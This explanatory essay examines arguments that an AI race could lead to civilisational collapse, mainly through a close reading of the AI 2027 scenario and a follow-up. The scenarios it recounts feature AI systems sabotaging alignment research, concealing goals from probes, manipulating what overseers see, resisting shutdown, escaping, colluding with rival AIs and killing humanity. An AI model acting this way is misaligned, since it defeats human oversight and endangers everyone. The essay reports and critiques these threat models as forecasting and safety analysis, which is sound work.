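# Could a Race to Build Advanced AI End in Civilisational Collapse? The Arguments and the Evidence

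## What is meant by a race, by collapse, and by the claim that one leads to the other

An AI race is a situation in which companies or governments build advanced AI faster, or with less care, than they would if they had no rivals. Some researchers argue that such a race could end in disaster for all of humanity. They say developers who fear losing will keep skimping on safety as their systems grow more powerful, until one of those systems, or a war over them, does irreversible damage. Critics answer that the race is mostly rhetoric, that rivals have good reasons to hold back, or that the damage from such a failure would not be that widespread.

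Those who believe the race has a prize think it is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They expect developers to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) suggests that 10,000 copies of an AI capable of world-class AI research, each running at a hundred times human pace, might make many decades of progress in a few months. If something like that is possible, a lead of a few weeks could grow into one that no rival can close. That gives the frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models (OpenAI and Anthropic are two), a strong reason to want to be first.

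### Ordinary competition and a race dynamic

Competition between companies mostly benefits the public. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, gives the example of a price war, which hurts every firm in it but lowers prices for customers. It reserves the term "technological race" for a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first.

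In a race of that kind, a company gives up more by spending a month on testing than it otherwise would. Suppose one company cuts its safety work to get ahead. The others fall behind, and each can recover its place by doing the same. Once they have all cut safety work, they are in roughly the same order as at the start, but every system is riskier. Askell and colleagues describe this as the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. All the companies would prefer that everyone be careful, but none can bring that about alone.

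A race dynamic is a situation in which each developer moves faster, or takes more risk, because it fears that a rival will finish first. This fear distinguishes racing from other competition, such as hurrying because customers are waiting. A company that cancels a month of tests because it expects a rival to launch is racing, even if the rival had no such plan.

Some authors include the loss of safety in their definition of a race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as a race among developers or "state-like actors" that raises the risk of their releasing unsafe systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise take racing to involve a willingness to give up some safety for an advantage. These definitions assume that racing reduces safety, which the argument has to prove, since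 a developer could in principle move faster by hiring more people and still test as thoroughly as before.

Drug makers also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalise drug companies for their failures, which raises the minimum level of safety to one most people can accept. They doubt that AI companies face the same pressure. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. They acknowledge that their main assumption is that being first is valuable, though in many industries late entrants do better than pioneers because they can copy them. A front-runner with a comfortable lead also has less reason to trade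 safety for speed, so a close race is more dangerous.

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's explanation of why the leader in a close race might not stop when things look dangerous. Engineers may be able to invent or install some safety mechanisms only when a system is nearly complete, so the leader would have to halt and do that work while the runner-up caught up. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, would let safety work keep up, but a developer that paces alone may lose its place in the race.

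Governments can in principle set a minimum standard for all the companies in a race at once, but states that race each other have no authority above them. They have to rely on agreements that they may not trust each other to keep, and they also have armies. People easily confuse the two kinds of race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the real race is among mostly American companies, and that the contest between the United States and China began as a fiction. Someone who says an American company must hurry because of China is using the race between states to justify the race between companies, and needs evidence about both.

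Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two races separately. In their example of the military race, leaders believe that a new AI weapon carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, but that without it they have a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders might build the weapon. Even if it guaranteed victory, building it would be rational only if the leaders considered defeat at least about a tenth as bad as human extinction. If both sides took independent 10 per cent risks, the chance of at least one causing extinction would be 19 per cent, and neither side would be any further ahead.

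Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the choice has this structure. They argue that a state does better by holding back if it considers the danger to itself and the chance that racing will prompt its opponent to race too.

### Three different endings

Writers on this subject use "collapse" loosely, and it covers at least three outcomes.

Civilisational collapse is a rapid, lasting and worldwide loss of the institutions, production and order that most people depend on, though survivors may rebuild. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, which could happen even if the population remained large, healthy and rich.

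Collapse in this sense is broader than what specialists usually count as an existential catastrophe, which permanently destroys humanity's prospects. According to the reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes, and a collapse qualifies only if it is both global and irreversible. A worldwide breakdown followed by two centuries of rebuilding would count as a collapse here but not as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

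The distinction matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence for one ending is not evidence for another. Humans live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every major economy would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone. The claim that a collapse would be permanent also needs its own argument, since a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later.

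Most scenarios that people call "collapse" end in one of the other two outcomes, and very few describe survivors rebuilding. In the race ending of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, for instance, humanity goes extinct.

### The argument as five claims

With the terms in place, the case that a race leads to disaster comes down to five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Rivals are racing to build advanced AI.
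2. Racing makes them less careful about safety.
3. Because they are less careful, a dangerous failure gets through.
4. The failure reaches civilisational scale.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave an early and influential statement of this argument. They list the race as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that escape control. Unlike the other three, the race can cause harm even if nobody intends it and no engineer makes a mistake, because the danger comes from the competitive situation in which everyone is working. They judge that if humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason will be a failure to stop these races.

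Their historical evidence supports a much more modest conclusion. Ford, under pressure from foreign car makers, planned the Pinto on a schedule of only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes of the new plane killed 346 people. These cases support the second and third claims fairly well. They don't support the fourth, and they count against the fifth, because a jury found Ford liable and regulators grounded Boeing's plane. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands, but that company was cutting costs as its profits fell, not racing to be first.

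The later claims are harder to study because nobody has observed the events they describe. Researchers partly make up for this with tabletop exercises, which are structured role-plays of an invented crisis in which people act as governments, companies or AIs.

### Three routes to disaster

Most writers have in mind losing control of a misaligned AI system. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Some definitions are less strict. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization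 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control requires a system with the capability to undermine control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Competition affects deployment most directly, since companies in a hurry may grant wide permissions and spend less on safeguards. Loss of control could end in human extinction or disempowerment.

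An AI race could lead to war between rivals even if no AI goes rogue. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states have often gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance. They also note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, which makes bombing the other's data centres a desperate step. Hendrycks and colleagues add that war could start by accident, in a "flash war" where automated defences on both sides respond to a false alarm before any human can intervene. "Collapse" is more often the right word for the outcome of war than for the outcomes of the other routes. Vold and Harris note that experts give a fairly low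 probability to extinction from nuclear war, partly because extinction would probably have to come after the war itself, through ruined land and shortages.

Humans may be displaced gradually, without any disaster. Firms that hand work to cheaper and faster AI systems outcompete firms that keep people, and armies face a similar choice. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but after enough of them people depend on systems they no longer understand. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegating decisions becomes disempowerment only when people have permanently lost any realistic way to take them back.

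A race could contribute to collapse through the misuse of widely available AI, although such misuse could also happen without a race. A company with no competitors could still sell a terrorist group a model that helps it make a pathogen. But rivalry pushes developers to release strong models sooner and with weaker safeguards, so more people have them. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the skill and access to create new pathogens, and they feared that AI assistants would multiply that number.

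The five claims describe loss of control best and fit the other routes less well. In the case of war, the failure in the third claim is a failure of deterrence, which mutual fear could cause even if every laboratory were careful. In gradual displacement, people give up their oversight without anything breaking down in the usual sense.

### What the race itself adds

Some arithmetic helps here. All the numbers below are invented.

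Say there is an 80 per cent chance that rivals are racing. If they are, there is a 75 per cent chance that safety suffers; if it does, a 30 per cent chance that a dangerous failure gets through; if one does, a 20 per cent chance that it reaches civilisational scale; and if it does, a 50 per cent chance that nobody stops it in time. Multiplied together:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.018

That is 1.8 per cent. The claims do not have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

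The race adds less than 1.8 percentage points of risk, because companies would still build powerful AI without a race, and some of it might still go wrong. Suppose careful developers let a dangerous failure through 10 per cent of the time instead of 30, and the last two figures stay the same. The risk without a race is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 1 per cent. The same 1 per cent risk applies in the 40 per cent of cases where rivals do not race, or race without harming safety, which adds 0.4 points to the 1.8. The total risk is therefore 2.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without any race, so the race adds 1.2 percentage points.

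Much of the dispute is about that last figure, which can fall even as the total risk rises. Someone might think that aligning a superintelligence is so hard that even careful developers would let a dangerous failure through 28 per cent of the time. The total risk then rises to about 2.9 per cent, but the race adds only about 0.1 of a point, because caution hardly helps. Someone who thinks careful developers would fail just 1 per cent of the time gets a lower total, about 1.8 per cent, but nearly all of it comes from the race, so this more optimistic person has the stronger reason to want the race to end.

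The subtraction also compares a world that may race with a world in which nobody does. One company does not create the second world by dropping out, since its rivals can carry on. Its exit may reduce the risk by much less than 1.2 points, or even increase it if that company was the most careful developer.

The comparison also depends on time. A hazard rate is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. A slower and more careful world with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year would still reach a cumulative risk of 2.2 per cent in about 22 years, so anyone who wants to slow the race has to show that developers would use the extra years to lower that rate.

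## How the race ending of AI 2027 is argued

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) argues all five claims through a single story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to 2030, and splits into two endings in late 2027. In the race ending, a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that its own researchers suspect of working against them. Humanity is dead by mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops using the system and humanity survives.

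### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until he broke with the company in 2024 and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. His reputation as a forecaster comes largely from a 2021 blog post about the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date might take the 2021 post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though Alexander is also a co-author of the scenario. The other three authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips. Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

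The AI 2027 team started from the present, wrote the first few months, and kept asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then went back to the point where the endings split and wrote a more hopeful branch. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants informed the plot, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The group has run the exercise over 30 times. The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, which the group considers the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

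Writing the scenario in chronological order helps avoid a common fault of disaster stories, which is to choose the disaster first and work backwards. It does less to correct assumptions that all the authors share.

### Automated research and a stolen model

OpenBrain's strategy is to have AI do AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues express the speed-up as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

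| Date in the story | OpenBrain's system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. This speeds up the company's AI research only fourfold at first, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and Agent-3 is still poor at judging which experiments are worth running. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research itself. With 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed, the company makes a year's progress every week.

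OpenBrain takes this step partly to beat China and its American competitors. But a company with no competitors would also want faster research, so the step would probably happen anyway. Competition among the American companies even creates some pressure for caution. In July 2027 the trailing companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President is already on its side.

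In AI 2027, the theft of a trained model and the events around it depend on a rivalry between states. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has roughly 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese government pools its companies' research and sends most new chips to one very large site. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. The United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

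In AI 2027, rivalry also weakens oversight through secrecy, without anyone deciding to skip a test. To stop further leaks, the government requires security clearances, and people at OpenBrain who are sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their influence because officials fear they might talk to the press.

In the scenario, by August 2027 American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and China has 10 per cent. DeepCent is two months behind, and AI multiplies the speed of its research by 10, compared with 25 in America. At 25 times the old human pace, two months of work equal about four years of research, so each government believes that a small lag could become a decisive military gap.

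The same figures suggest that the leader could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. OpenBrain has twice China's computing power, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the gap is more likely to widen than to narrow. The White House has a plan to take over the trailing American companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, but the plan plays no part in the race ending. Chinese diplomats explore the possibility of arms control with the Americans, without success.

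### Agent-4 and the vote

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a written specification of how its systems should behave, but training does not make Agent-4 adopt it. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow area the evaluators cannot tell honest claims from those that only look honest, so they reward both equally. Agent-4 therefore pursues success at its tasks and progress in AI research, and treats the other rules as a nuisance.

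This kind of misalignment doesn't depend on a race, since a monopolist using the same methods would get the same system. Competition could still affect how hard OpenBrain tries to prevent it, and at this stage the company has about ten researchers with real experience of aligning superhuman AI.

The assumption that training would go wrong in this way matters most to the story's ending, in which everyone dies, but it has the least quantitative work behind it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team never had a forecast of alignment comparable to its forecasts of capabilities. He thinks the choice to make the AI misaligned probably came from the team's median view at the start. He thinks the particular goals they gave it are perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely, and the scenario's own appendix acknowledges that Agent-4 might well care about humans to some extent.

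Agent-4 plans to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself. It doesn't try to escape, because the leading companies own most of the world's chips. An escaped copy would have less computing power than the systems still inside the companies, and people might notice it. By staying, Agent-4 gains influence over the company and later the government.

Researchers find two signs that Agent-4 may have a hostile goal. When they add random noise to copies of it, its performance on some alignment tasks improves. Noise would normally make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover during tasks unrelated to either. Each sign has a possible innocent explanation, and the probes are prone to false alarms. The researchers can't show that Agent-4 has a hostile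 goal, but they can show that their methods would fail to detect or remove one. They ask the company to stop using Agent-4 and to have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement.

Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and there is a public outcry. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Rivalry matters more in this vote than anywhere else in the story. Those who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead. Any company could make the first argument, but the second applies only when a rival is close behind. If DeepCent were two years behind, the same evidence would strongly support pausing for a few months to check, and two members changing sides would reverse the vote.

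The committee also faces pressures other than competition with a foreign rival. AI Futures Project's *Summary* notes that the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down. The chief executive also offers a comfortable compromise, which is to continue at almost full speed with extra safety training and better monitoring. A committee with no foreign rival to worry about might have accepted that too.

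### From the vote to the end

After the vote, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but the problem remains. In November 2027, Agent-4 produces Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

From this point on, misalignment alone could explain most of the story. Agent-5 makes itself useful, controls what evidence the committee sees, and gets more autonomy in return. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the story would still work if Agent-5 lobbied only as well as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Rivalry makes the lobbying easier, because one of Agent-5's selling points is that it could help the military win the arms race if it had more autonomy.

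China then asks for a treaty. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and the Chinese leader fears both American power and misaligned AI, which his own safety researchers have warned him about. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

The Americans' refusal is hard to explain as a race dynamic. Fear of losing can account for the October vote, when the pursuer was two months behind. By November the lead has grown and the pursuer wants to stop, and a front-runner in that position ought to have less to lose by being cautious, as Askell and colleagues argued. The refusal makes sense only if the Americans want what winning would bring badly enough to gamble for it even when competition is weak. Some leaders might well reason that way, but the plot depends on this assumption, which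 is separate from the race dynamic.

In the race ending of AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, though nobody notices at the time. Medicines improve, the economy booms, and the critics who predicted disaster look foolish.

In the race ending, the American AI Agent-5 tells the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Each country sets up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories without the usual bureaucratic rules, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. A misaligned AI could probably acquire an industrial base without an arms race, since investors would pay for factories anyway. But it would have to wait longer and might have more trouble persuading generals to take humans out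 of military decisions.

The two countries make peace in 2029 and agree to replace their AI systems with a common successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both nations. But the two misaligned systems have designed it as a compromise between their own goals. The human arms race is over before the killing starts, but ending it has not helped because humans no longer make the real decisions.

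By 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and it begins to expand into land where people live. In the middle of that year, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Consensus-1 does this because people are in the way of the expansion, not because a rival has pushed it to.

Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of this last step, a misaligned AI killing all humans, below 50 per cent, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very little of such a system's resources, and it might care about them slightly. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has also objected that human defences would be improving at the same time. The story therefore makes a stronger case for disempowerment than for extinction. It hardly describes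 a civilisational collapse, because production and public order hold up very well until the final months.

### The other ending

The slowdown ending begins with the same committee and evidence, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fear of misalignment.

OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They put the same questions to isolated copies, whose contradictory answers prove that Agent-4 has been hiding its research, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to reason in readable English, so any plotting would show up. It is also much slower at research, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

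This caution uses up the American lead, and by December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent are level. A plan that goes unused in the race ending saves OpenBrain. The President effectively closes the projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share rises to 50 per cent. AI 2027 thus ends most of the race among American companies, but the race between states continues. China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss several agreements but reach none.

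Perhaps the clearest example of a race dynamic in AI 2027 comes from the ending in which humanity survives. By January 2028 OpenBrain has trained Safer-2, which is aligned. DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts an alignment method that takes little time and seems convincing to everyone involved, but the method fails.

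OpenBrain doesn't become very careful either. Some of its researchers beg for more time before it builds a superintelligence, but it refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The superintelligence turns out to be aligned. DeepCent's system secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space, and the stronger American system accepts. In 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. People everywhere become richer, while a small group of executives and officials controls the AI systems that run the world.

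The two endings of AI 2027 aren't evidence of what the vote would cause, because the authors also chose what follows from it. Humanity survives the second ending partly because a few months are enough to solve alignment. If alignment took five years, both votes could have the same outcome. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while trying to write a happy ending that didn't depend on such a quick solution, but struggled to produce anything that seemed realistic, because a long slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe.

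The slowdown ending therefore assumes that careful developers would fail much less often than hasty ones, and the scenario has no independent evidence for that. AI 2027 favours the vote to slow down but doesn't recommend the rest of that branch. AI 2040, a later scenario from the same team, describes what they would like to see instead.

### What a story can show

A detailed scenario can test whether a path makes sense from start to finish. A general claim that a misaligned AI takes over can leave it vague where the AI gets its computing power, or why nobody turns it off, but AI 2027 had to be specific. Readers who disagree can then point to the month where they think the story goes wrong. The AI Futures Project offers them $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a high-quality alternative scenario. Lifland was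 disappointed by how few good alternatives people wrote.

A scenario can't show how likely its outcome is. Added detail tends to make a story more convincing, but it also makes it less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 per cent.

However, a sequence of the most likely events can also be misleading. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a wild event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the likelier option every month will never include it, but the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the scenario probably had too few surprises.

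The 11 per cent would also be a poor estimate of the danger, since many of the steps have substitutes. China could catch up without stealing anything, and the AI could gain officials' trust without an arms race. Lifland thinks that once everyone defers to misaligned systems, any of several causes would be enough to produce the outcome. Two steps are harder to replace. The AI has to have goals incompatible with human control, and people have to leave it in place after seeing warning signs. Someone who doubts either step can reject the ending while accepting nearly everything else in the story.

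AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast becomes less certain as it goes on. Up to 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For the automation of research in 2027, they gave roughly their median guess and thought the real pace could be five times slower or faster. After that, they were guessing at the strategy of systems cleverer than themselves, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. When Kokotajlo introduced the scenario, he said he hoped it would "rhyme with reality".

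### How the forecasts have fared

The authors have graded their own predictions twice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by AI Futures Project in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 per cent, but they trusted that figure less because nearly half of those predictions concern computing power.

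Some of the misses were large. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would score 85 per cent on a well-known test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, such as the prediction that companies would find uses for unreliable agents.

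The AI Futures Project graded the scenario a second time in its forecast update for the second quarter of 2026, estimating that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. It judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged its companies' AI projects or given computing power the priority it has in the story. The predicted gap between the countries was about right: by one index of capabilities, China was about seven months behind, compared with six in the scenario.

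These results give mixed support to the scenario's argument about racing. Technical progress was slower than forecast but broadly followed the predicted course. The state-run Chinese effort, which in the scenario leads to the theft and then to the two-month lag, had not appeared. The leading American companies were up to two months apart, rather than the predicted three to nine.

AI 2027 has a single clear leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors began writing in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that they could see the gap closing by the time they published, but reflecting that would have meant changing the whole plot. A closer race gives each company less room to slow down, and the companies don't trust one another. But it also means more centres of power to check each other, and more AI systems that people could use to watch for a rogue one. Lifland isn't sure which effect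 is stronger.

The forecast dates have moved later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task was 2027 when the team began writing, 2028 when it published, and later 2030. When it became clear that AI was improving faster again, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Full coding automation is the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. FutureSearch's *Parts of a 2025 forecast of dangerous AI have started to come* (2026) describes the same shift. FutureSearch had supplied independent and more cautious forecasts for the scenario, and the AI 2027 team moved towards its view during 2025 before it "snapped back" early in 2026.

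The second-quarter update shortened the timelines slightly again. It also clarified that all these dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Because the dates depend on that assumption, they can't be evidence that nobody will slow the race.

The race ending depends less on the year superhuman coding arrives than on how quickly superintelligence follows. The scenario puts about nine months between the two, which is why a two-month lag looks so frightening. Lifland's own median for roughly the same stretch is two years, and his 80th percentile is about ten. If it took ten years, a three-month pause to investigate a suspicious system would do little harm to the leader's position, and the case for voting to continue would be much weaker.

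### The dispute over the timeline model

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the calculation behind the original date. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist, who went through the program that the authors had used, some 300 lines of code.

The forecast relied heavily on time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. If the horizon doubles every six months, growth is exponential. The forecast also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling is faster than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it began at one minute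 or one hour. If every doubling took six months, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

A curve like that needs a strong justification, and titotal argued that AI 2027 hadn't given one. Its team released an improved model in June 2025, but titotal said most of the objections still stood.

Lifland accepted some of the technical points and changed the model, but rejected nearly all of the argument against doing this kind of exercise. The authors thought a flawed model was better than none, because publishing it let other people see the reasoning and attack it. Others took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* reported an independent test of the code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the assumption looked suspicious, but still defended using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*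 welcomed the scrutiny but objected that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

The AI Futures Project has since moved some way towards its critic on the central point. In its second-quarter update, it wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", among them that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth and that the assumption chosen can change the answer enormously. It added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The project concedes in the update that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

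Even if titotal's critique is entirely correct, most of the argument for the race ending is unaffected. The critique is about when AI will be able to automate research. It doesn't cover whether such a system would be misaligned, or whether a committee worried about China would keep using it.

### Whether the story feeds the race

Some critics worry that a scenario like this encourages the race it warns about. An official could come away believing that a two-month lead decides who controls the future, and conclude that America should go faster. The plot lends some support to that conclusion. Humanity survives only in the branch where the United States concentrates its computing power and stays ahead of China, and that branch ends with a world government under obvious American control.

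The race ending, however, is largely a warning against that line of thought. Agent-5 uses the contest with China as an excuse for its own wider deployment, and the officials who want to win are the easiest to persuade. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch. According to Lifland, they included a second ending partly because a single one might have made them seem more certain of disaster than they were. He told AXRP that readers focused on the year in the title more than the team had expected. It would be hard to establish whether any of those readers sped up AI development as a result, since the companies and governments concerned were already competing when the scenario came out.

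## Other scenarios: several leaders, slow displacement, and an agreed delay

In AI 2027, one American company is clearly ahead, an AI system schemes its way to power, and governments fail to agree on a slowdown in time. Other writers have changed one or another of these premises, which usually changes the ending.

### Three companies a month apart

By early 2026 the leading American companies were much closer together than AI 2027 had assumed. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, also fights back in this scenario. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027 it lets the company shut it down without resisting, which Kokotajlo now considers a flaw in that story.

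In the close race, the companies first compete to get products to market. They need revenue to pay for computing power, so they sell systems that some of their engineers want to keep working on. While updating the software that dispenses drugs in a hospital network, NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The company finds that the model had identified the danger and not reported it. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while Elaris uses 7 per cent and OpenBrain 3.

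In autumn 2027 Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy and allies itself with China's own misaligned system. The President orders Agent-4 shut down. It escapes, posts itself online, and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen start using it, and many countries let it aim their drones and missiles. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

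The AIs then make a deal. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and Elaris's system, which is aligned, would rather give up most of outer space than risk a war. The Chinese system gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the remaining quarter. A public arms control treaty provides cover for the deal. To enforce the treaty, countries switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for a few months. This throws the economy into disarray, but the treaty holds and humanity survives.

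According to the AI Futures Project, a close race increases the pressure on companies to neglect safety, brings powerful systems into public use sooner, and produces a wider variety of them. The author gave the pressure little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent on alignment in AI 2027. In the close-race scenario, early release helps because hospital deaths and a wave of unemployment prepare the public and the government to act, and variety helps because one company gets alignment right.

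But variety also makes it more likely that some company gets alignment wrong. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 20 per cent chance of building an aligned system (an invented figure). There is then a 49 per cent chance that at least one succeeds and a 99 per cent chance that at least one fails. Companies that use similar methods would tend to fail together, which would lower the 49 per cent figure. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether an aligned system can contain a misaligned one.

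The scenario's answer is hopeful, partly because its author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. The author also thought the deal could plausibly break down and lead to world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic. A war fought with AI-controlled missiles and newly designed pathogens would be much more likely to lead to civilisational collapse than anything in AI 2027, but nobody has written the war branch in the same detail.

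### Losing control without a takeover

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubted that a catastrophe would involve one malicious system catching its creators by surprise, and described two other ways it could happen.

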